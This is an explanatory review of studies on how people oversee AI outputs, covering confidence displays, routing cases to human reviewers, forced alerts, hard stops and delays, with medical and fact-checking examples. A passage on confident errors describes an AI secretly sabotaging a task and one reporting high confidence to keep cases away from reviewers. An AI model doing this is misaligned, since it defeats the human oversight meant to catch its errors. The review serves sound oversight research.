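For half of the participants, the AI was right 89% of the time. Its ratings separated true accounts from false ones with an AUC of 0.90, but the participants' own ratings, made after seeing the AI's, reached only 0.76. Earlier research suggests that people detect lies no better than chance unless they use special methods. Someone who does no better than chance has no useful evidence to add, so she should adopt the AI's rating. Participants who thought they were better than the AI departed from its ratings more, but the correlation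 was only 0.34, so this belief explains a small part of the result.

Because a false accusation can do serious harm, it is reasonable to require a higher probability before accusing someone, but that harm doesn't make the person any less likely to be lying. A fraud investigator who disliked false accusations could accept the AI's 90% and still decide that 90% is not enough. Loconte and colleagues asked for a single rating on a scale from lie to truth, so participants may have mixed their estimate of whether someone was lying with their decision about whether to accuse them. Nothing happened to anyone they accused, and participants had no financial incentive to be right.

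### When overruling the AI reflects real knowledge

As with drug alerts, the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether a reviewer has knowledge the AI lacks. A better measure is how often she is right when her final answer differs from the AI's, but this measure requires a reliable answer to check against.

For *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Laboratory analysis of tissue samples had established the right answers. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heatmap but gave no confidence score, so the study is evidence about how doctors weigh AI advice in general rather than how they use confidence scores.

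The study's counts imply that the endoscopists were right 69% of the time without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time. In 16% of all decisions, they made a wrong final diagnosis despite correct AI advice. Their final answer differed from the AI's in 220 of 1,034 decisions, and they were right in 55 of those (25%). Any knowledge they had that the AI lacked was rarely evident when they overruled it.

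Participants resisted correct advice almost as often as wrong advice. They kept their initial diagnosis 64% of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right, and 71% of the time when it was right and the AI was wrong. In later interviews, they often couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said that it "did not feel right". The researchers suggest that displaying the AI's confidence might help, but they did not test this.

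Hospital records show that such resistance can fade with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

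The decline could mean that radiologists learned how good the software was, or that they stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic quality. Follow-up scans don't settle the question either. After radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but some clots may also have dissolved with treatment.

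The best-known evidence that professionals can spot bad scores comes from a child-welfare hotline. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses government records to rate, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. For some of the highest-risk cases, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

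A technical fault then created an unplanned experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This pattern was weaker for scores that were too high.

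A worker who ignored the scores completely could produce the same pattern, since her own judgment would tend to agree with the correct score more than with the faulty one. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so workers were paying it some attention. The study can't show that the overrides protected children, because a score counted as faulty if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, and most of the errors were small.

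The workers had an advantage over the endoscopists. They heard what the caller said, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. They could therefore still see the information when the tool's inputs wrongly showed a zero. The radiologists who received a clinical history had a similar advantage over CheXpert, and they performed better with the history than without it. Participants in the lie-detection experiment had only the written account and no training in how to judge it.

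Reviewers may know something useful that the AI doesn't, but that doesn't justify discounting its score heavily in every case. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best combination of the AI's probabilities with those of radiologists who had seen the clinical history would have an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. With so small an improvement, the radiologists' knowledge should have changed relatively few of the AI's answers, and a radiologist can't tell which ones from an 80% on a confidence display.

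Two randomised trials suggest that child-welfare staff can benefit from scores while keeping their discretion. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score for some families but not others. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

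Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, studied teams deciding which families to investigate. They randomised by household whether the team could see the scores from a similar tool. A social worker typically read the scores aloud before the team discussed the case. Across 4,681 cases, they found that access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. Workers also looked more carefully at the additional information the tool highlighted. A score can therefore improve a decision by prompting people to examine evidence they might have missed, as well as by changing their estimate of the risk.

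## Whether showing confidence improves decisions

The child-welfare trials compared teams that saw a score with teams that didn't. Confidence scores need the same kind of test, because a reviewer who sees an AI's answer and its confidence may do better only because of the answer. Developers can also leave the confidence score off the screen and show reviewers the evidence behind the answer, or use the score to decide which cases go to a person.

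### Trials with and without a score

In an early test, people used the AI's confidence score but did not make better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so the AI was unsure more often than usual.

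People who didn't see the AI's confidence score switched to the AI at about the same rate whatever the score was. Those who saw it switched more often when the score was above 80%. This happened even among participants who had to decide whether to hand over the case before seeing the AI's answer. But their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

Showing the confidence score had no detectable benefit, apparently because participants couldn't improve on the AI's answers when it was unsure. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band, including the lowest. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so seeing the score could change few of their answers. The experiment could have missed a small benefit because it divided its 72 participants among eight versions of the task.

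Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. According to Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, the explanations were compared with showing confidence alone. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding explanations to a confidence score, and doesn't show whether the score itself helped.

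Later trials have found gains, losses and no effect. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs by choosing among six labels. Participants were right 36% of the time on their own. They then saw the labels ranked by an AI, and one group also saw the probability of each label, with a coloured bar. That group was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the group that saw only the ranking.

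Anyone who always chose the AI's first label would have been right 59% of the time. The probabilities may therefore have helped by leading people to follow the AI more often, which was sensible because it was much more accurate than they were. The five-point gain doesn't show that people became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no significant benefit from showing probabilities in either of two experiments. On logic questions from the law-school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and people who also saw a probability for each option were right 47.0% of the time. On visual puzzles, the group that saw probabilities had the highest average, 60.5%, but it did not differ significantly from the other groups with AI help. Each group had only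 20 people, so the experiments could detect only large effects. In the puzzle experiment, half of the answers shown to the answer-only group also came from a different model.

In one trial, the effect of showing the AI's confidence depended on how good the AI was. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was worse than people at the task, about as good, or better. Some participants saw only the AI's top answer, while others saw its confidence in each of 16 categories as shades of green.

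Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best AI, had no significant effect with the middle one, and lowered the odds by 23% with the worst. Someone who would otherwise have been right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best AI and 64% with the worst. Displaying confidence also made people less likely to switch to the best AI's answers and more likely to switch to the worst AI's.

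The least accurate AI also had the worst-calibrated confidence. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the poor calibration misled people, but they could not separate its effect from that of poor accuracy. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, so confidence may not explain the whole difference.

Whether a confidence score helped depended partly on whether people could do better than the AI on the low-scoring cases. In Zhang and colleagues' study they could not, although the score was well calibrated. People advised by the worst image classifier were more accurate than the classifier, but its score seems to have misled them. When an AI is far better than its users, as it was with the plants and animals, a score can also raise accuracy just by making them defer more.

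Reviewers may also need help judging their own chance of being right. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found that, in some situations, people who saw only the AI's confidence did worse than people whose display accounted for both the AI's likelihood of being right and their own.

Across the wider literature, showing the AI's confidence has made no clear difference to how well people perform with AI help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither comparison differed significantly between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that did not.

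Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. When people were more accurate, people and the AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one bird-identification task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an AI's answer.

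The finding on confidence is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because the experiments that displayed confidence also differed from the others in their tasks and participants. An average near zero could also combine benefits in some settings with harm in others, as in the image experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues found very large differences between experiments and could not explain most of that variation.

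### Marking doubtful words and actions

Uncertainty highlighting colours the words in a language model's answer for which the model's confidence was lowest, which should help readers see where to look.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether showing a model's confidence improves decisions. Each of 400 people answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good. One group saw plain advice. Another group saw advice with some words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%.

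On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting resisted wrong advice significantly more often than people who saw plain advice. They also followed correct advice somewhat less often, though not significantly so, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. On the jar questions, by the strictest measure, highlighting made people less willing to adopt advice that would have improved their estimates.

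A third group saw plain advice followed by a sentence reminding them to verify it. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved how well people separated good advice from bad, and it did so only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so the reminder's advantage could be due to chance. They expect people to stop noticing a fixed reminder over time.

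Word probabilities are a weak basis for highlighting because a model can split probability between "large" and "big" when the claim itself is not in doubt, and can assign high probability to every word of a statement that contains a false date. Participants in this experiment were not told how the researchers had chosen the coloured words.

Poelitz and colleagues separated the effect of a warning from how accurately it was targeted. They used records of a puzzle task in which a person described pieces and GPT-4.1 chose and placed them. Only 36% of the placements in the study were correct. They showed 210 people these exchanges and asked what they would do after each move. Most participants could not see the board and had to rely on the AI's message.

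| What participants saw | Would accept right moves | Would accept wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

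The hedges in the third row worked well because the researchers knew the right answers and hedged only the wrong moves, which no working system can do. The hedges in the fourth row followed the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUC of 0.5 on these moves, no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. Compared with the description alone, these hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by 7 percentage points and acceptance of right moves by more than 18.

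The precise description, which contained no warning, reduced the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left the acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. People could compare the description with the instruction and see whether the AI had picked the wrong piece.

### Showing evidence instead of confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Skilled raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that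 answer.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time. When the researchers took the majority verdict of several people on each sentence, accuracy rose to 80.6%.

The researchers then varied which parts of the AI's output people saw. They ran ten conditions, averaging 72 people each, and each person took part in only one. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the AI was less accurate than unaided raters, at 60.5% versus an average of 69.3%.

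| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% accuracy | 61.5% accuracy |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better than unaided | Significantly worse than unaided |
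| Verdict only | Significantly better than unaided | No significant change |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy in that group was 73.3%, significantly higher than without help. No other form of help produced a significant overall gain.

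Reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Both support a single answer, so a rater who finds them convincing will be wrong whenever the AI is. Quotations leave the conclusion to the rater, and Jain and colleagues suggest that they can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Search results alone and opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because raters ignored them.

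Showing low confidence did not prevent over-reliance. The interface described 65% as low confidence, so raters who were shown confidence on any of these 280 sentences saw a low value. They would have done better to trust their own judgment over the verdict, but when the AI was wrong, people who saw the verdict with its confidence did worse than unaided raters. It is less clear that adding confidence lowered accuracy further, because the verdict alone also lowered accuracy, and that result only just missed statistical significance.

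People seem to value evidence when it is easy to reach. The 208 participants in *Show me the evidence* could open the AI's source documents with one click while fact-checking. They most often named these documents as their most useful information, whether the AI's stated certainty was high or low. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, which suggests an explanation can replace checking. Every participant saw a certainty score, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the score would have helped.

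Explanations can sometimes help people find errors. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with logic questions, people who saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 47.5% and 27.5%. The results may differ from those in fact-checking because a reader can test a logical argument against the question on the page, while an argument about a factual claim depends on facts the reader has to look up.

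The effect of assistance also changed as raters gained experience with the task. Jain and colleagues ran a later round with raters from the same pool, whose unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence significantly reduced it. A display that helps new reviewers could therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

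### Using confidence to route cases

In routing, the confidence score determines whether the AI or a person decides a case, so reviewers don't have to interpret the score. A developer collects cases with known answers, and records the AI's confidence and the answers people give without its help. For each threshold, the developer works out how accurate the results would be if the AI decided the cases above it and people decided the rest. The developer then applies the most accurate threshold to new cases. If it is 62%, an answer with 80% confidence goes through without review, and a case with 55% confidence goes to a person.

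The benefit over using the AI alone depends on how many cases go to people and how much better they are on those cases:

gain in accuracy = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

With a threshold of 62%, Jain and colleagues sent people 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. On these sentences, the majority verdict of unaided raters was right about 71.3% of the time, and the AI about 60.5%. This 10.8-point advantage on 14.6% of the sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

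The researchers then gave 264 raters the search results and quotations. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, higher than the AI alone, people alone, or routing without the evidence. Showing the confidence signal on screen had not prevented over-reliance, but the same signal was useful for choosing which sentences people should check.

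These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the results. But routing beat the AI alone across a range of thresholds below 74%, so the finding doesn't depend on one particular threshold. The percentages also understate the labour routing takes, since each majority verdict combined several people's ratings.

A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit on a wider range of tasks. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering expert knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people recruited online. They chose their thresholds on one set of questions and measured results on another, leaving out one dataset on which the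 AI made almost no mistakes.

On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority verdict of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points more than the AI alone. The study was far too small to rule out chance as the cause of such a gain.

The formula explains why the gain was so small. On the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and unaided people only 28.4%. Sending all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy, so the routing rules left between 93% and 99% of all questions with the AI. A perfect rule would have found the 8.9% of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong, but the model's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify them.

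Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose to 38.3%, just above the AI's. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions where the AI was right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

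The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done much better on the questions about expert knowledge. Still, the contrast with the DeepMind study shows that routing depends on whether reviewers do better than the AI when its confidence is low. The DeepMind raters, who could look up facts, did better than the AI on such sentences, whereas most of the people in the follow-up did worse.

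Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate routing would have been on their visual puzzles. Their rule took the AI's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities was large, and otherwise kept the participant's. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants who saw those probabilities and decided for themselves. This suggests that participants didn't make full use of the information in the probabilities. However, the researchers calculated the result afterwards from 20 people's answers, so the rule needs a proper test.

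Agarwal and colleagues propose giving most chest X-rays either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist. Their proposal also needs such a test because it is based on a model of how radiologists behave.

### Confident errors

Routing removes the reviewer from every case on which the AI is confident, including those it gets wrong. The DeepMind figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors in the 1,918 sentences, about 111 of them in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences that no one reviewed. Even if reviewers had made no mistakes, combined accuracy could not have risen above about 93.5%.

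A person who reviews every case and sees the AI's confidence might notice a confident error, but having people review every case may be worse overall. In the DeepMind study, unaided raters were less accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was confident, so they would have replaced many right answers with wrong ones.

The danger is greatest when the score is unrelated to the errors that matter. In Xu and colleagues' study, confidence had an AUC of about 0.50 on the three deception datasets, one of which tests whether an agent is secretly sabotaging a task. Routing by confidence would have sent reviewers an essentially random selection of these cases. Yet people sometimes noticed things in them that the AI missed, such as signs of manipulation and everyday fraud. Jain and colleagues warn that a more capable AI might sabotage the rating process. If it controlled its own confidence score,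 it could keep a case away from reviewers by reporting high confidence.

A less risky form of routing changes how much review a case gets but never removes it completely. In the MASAI mammography trial, scans with the highest AI risk scores went to two radiologists, as in standard reading, and the rest went to one.

Gommers and colleagues reported the trial's full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. In the interim results, AI had reduced the number of readings by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include some that the earlier reading missed, were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that removing the second reader from low-scoring scans caused more cancers to be missed.

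The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from routing, because the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists as well. It also doesn't show that the remaining reader was unnecessary.

A developer who lets confident answers through without review can still have people check a random sample of them. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on nearly 8% of the sentences above the threshold, so a sample of 100 would have contained about eight errors. Checking the sample would have shown roughly how common confident errors were, though errors outside it would have remained uncorrected.

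## Making reviewers acknowledge a signal or decide first

Besides routing cases to reviewers, a designer can change what a reviewer must do before moving on. The software can make her click on a warning, justify going ahead, wait, or give her own answer before seeing the AI's. Waiting and answering first are forms of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the technique to aviation and to medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

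### A click to acknowledge

Forced acknowledgment stops a reviewer from continuing until she responds to a signal. In its mildest form, she only has to click a button. This is meant to keep her from missing a warning. It takes her a second or two each time, and it probably makes her somewhat less attentive to later warnings, since people habituate to prompts.

The best test of a required response comes from prescribing software, and its result is not encouraging. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either an alert that required a response or the commercial software's ordinary alert, which did not. Both alerts were about ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with an NSAID, a common type of painkiller that includes ibuprofen.

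Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of those that didn't. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high when a response was required (95% interval 0.69 to 2.16). The trial can't rule out a modest benefit or a considerable harm, but it doesn't support the idea that requiring a response makes clinicians heed a warning.

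The likely reason is that most of these clinicians had seen the ordinary alert and disagreed with it. A click gives them no new information about the patient. This explanation fits the browser data from Akhawe and Felt, in which an extra click had no obvious effect.

An extra click could work differently if it came before the AI's answer. A reviewer who has to click to see the answer may decide she doesn't need it, and so rely on the AI less. If the click only dismisses a warning, she already has the answer and just has to click before using it.

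### Confirming a sepsis alert

Some systems prompt reviewers to enter a judgment as well as click to acknowledge a signal. TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns hospital staff about sepsis, has a page where clinicians enter their evaluation of each alert. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually.

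That response rate is high compared with the override rates for drug alerts. The alerts were also right more often than many hospital alerts. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, whereas criteria similar to those in the hospital's earlier system have been right less than 20% of the time elsewhere. In response to clinicians' feedback, the developers had changed the version at one hospital to raise an alert only after a sign of organ trouble.

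*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) compared patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert was confirmed within three hours.

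This doesn't show that confirming an alert saves lives, because nobody randomly assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the sepsis is easy to recognise, and those patients may be easier to treat. Well-staffed wards may also confirm alerts and give antibiotics faster. Statistical adjustment can only account for differences that are in the hospital records.

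An invented example shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 100 have sepsis that is hard to recognise. Whatever clinicians do with the alert, 10% of the first group and 20% of the second die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the others.

| | Obvious cases | Hard cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly confirmed | 80 | 40 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 13.3% |
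| Not promptly confirmed | 20 | 60 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 17.5% |

In this example, mortality is 4.2 points lower among the confirmed patients even though confirmation has no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences that the example ignores, and earlier treatment of sepsis plausibly does help. But even if the alerts saved lives, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of making clinicians respond from the effect of showing them the alert. To separate the two, a hospital would have to show every clinician the same alert and randomise whether it required a response, as Strom and colleagues did with alerts about painkillers.

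### An alert that blocks the work

A hard stop prevents an action altogether. Strom also led a trial of what he called a "nearly hard stop", which blocked an order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed it. The extra work is aimed at reviewers who notice a warning but give it too little weight.

The alert concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university health system where he ran the trial, that this was one of very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter." The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the nearly hard stop or the hospitals' existing practice of having a pharmacist intervene. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

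| Trial | What the new alert demanded | Orders dropped with the new alert | Orders dropped in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and painkillers | A response | 25% (114 of 464) | 28% (154 of 560) |
| Warfarin and antibiotic | Inconvenient certification | 57.2% (111 of 194) | 13.5% (20 of 148) |

The nearly hard stop had a very large effect. The two trials differed in their drugs and control groups as well as in the alert, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much the added inconvenience mattered. But both trials took place in the same health system during overlapping periods, and the contrast suggests that making an override inconvenient changes far more decisions than asking for a response.

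The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients who needed treatment right away had to wait for it, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

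If clinicians in the nearly-hard-stop group had dropped orders at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 instead of 111. The block prevented or postponed roughly 85 more orders, about 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled and how much harm the delays could have caused. The trial was too short and too small to determine either.

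The trial's main measure also doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Dropping the order counted as the desired response even if the patient needed both drugs and the clinician gave up only because the certification was tiresome. About 300 patients a year at two of Penn's hospitals receive both, which Strom says is sometimes justified, for instance for people with HIV. The nearly hard stop clearly changed what clinicians did, but there is no evidence that it made them better at judging which patients should have both drugs.

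Later reviews of hospital alerts also find that interrupting clinicians can change what they prescribe, but the evidence is uneven. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, found that randomised trials supported only alerts that interrupt the clinician, and warned that hard stops can delay treatment. Only 13 of its 69 studies were randomised trials, and just two of those hid the next assignment from the people enrolling participants, a basic protection against bias. Most of the other studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only about a fifth of those accounted for seasonal changes.

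An earlier review, which TechTarget covered, concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful design, user involvement, and checks for harm. Clinicians in one of the studies it reviewed accepted hard stops well, probably because they saw few of them.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* similarly thought that an alert should interrupt people only as much as the danger warrants. For an AI monitor, the right level of interruption also depends on the positive predictive value. The monitor in the earlier example raised 109 alerts, of which 9 were true. If each alert blocked the agent until someone completed an inconvenient form, people would fill in 100 forms to release harmless actions. They would probably learn to fill in the forms without reading the alerts, or find a way around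 the monitor.

A block makes most sense where the alert is usually right, the damage is hard to reverse and a delay does little harm. Deleting a production database is often hard to reverse and rarely urgent. But delaying an antibiotic can harm a patient with a serious infection.

### A delay

A delay only requires the reviewer to wait before deciding. It is meant to reduce quick acceptance, in which she understands the advice but doesn't compare it with the case. A ten-second delay on each of 50 prompts adds more than eight minutes, and reviewers may not spend that time thinking about the prompt.

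In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested delays on people answering 30 two-option school science questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. They learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and its confidence was well calibrated. People were right 67% of the time without the AI.

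One group had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer whenever their last trust rating was above 8. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy at those moments. In another group, people whose trust was below 5 saw "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's answer appeared. The researchers hoped this would make people take the advice more seriously, but it had little effect.

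This doesn't show that a pause works better after the advice than before it, because the two pauses had opposite purposes and appeared at opposite levels of trust. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because each group had about 30 people. But everyone had already answered and seen the AI's confidence, so the pause seems to have helped beyond what those two steps did.

The experiment also suggests that designers should use pauses selectively. Besides pauses, Srinivasan and Thomason tested showing people arguments against the AI's answer. These arguments reduced over-reliance when they appeared only at moments of high trust. When they appeared on every question, they helped less, and with an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse than those who saw no such arguments. A pause on every case could lose its effect in the same way, although the researchers didn't test one.

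Selective pauses require the system to detect when a reviewer trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust after every question, which would be tiresome at work. They also tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, using cues such as the AI's recent accuracy. Estimates from the best of five methods correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings in new sessions, and none of the methods detected moments of high trust well. A designer could instead trigger the pause with a low confidence score or a monitor alert, but that design would need its own trial.

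Taking more time doesn't always help reviewers reject wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to wrong advice more often, though this difference was a trend rather than a firm result. People worried about making a mistake may spend the extra time looking for reasons to agree with the AI, or may feel safer deferring to it because they can blame it afterwards.

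### A first answer before the AI's

The best-known form of cognitive forcing makes the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. She has to examine the case herself, so she can't start from the AI's answer. This is meant for reviewers who would otherwise not form their own opinion. But it takes more time, because a person has to do the same work as the AI, which removes much of the reason for using the AI.

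Much of the case for this design comes from *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions that would cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Three forcing designs required people either to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, to wait for it, or to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard (those high in "need for cognition").

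Later results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. If that pattern is general, forcing is least effective for people who need prompting to think carefully.

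### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether answering before seeing an AI's recommendation helps doctors notice that the AI has broken down. The 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

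The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In that last block, the sound and the picture on screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

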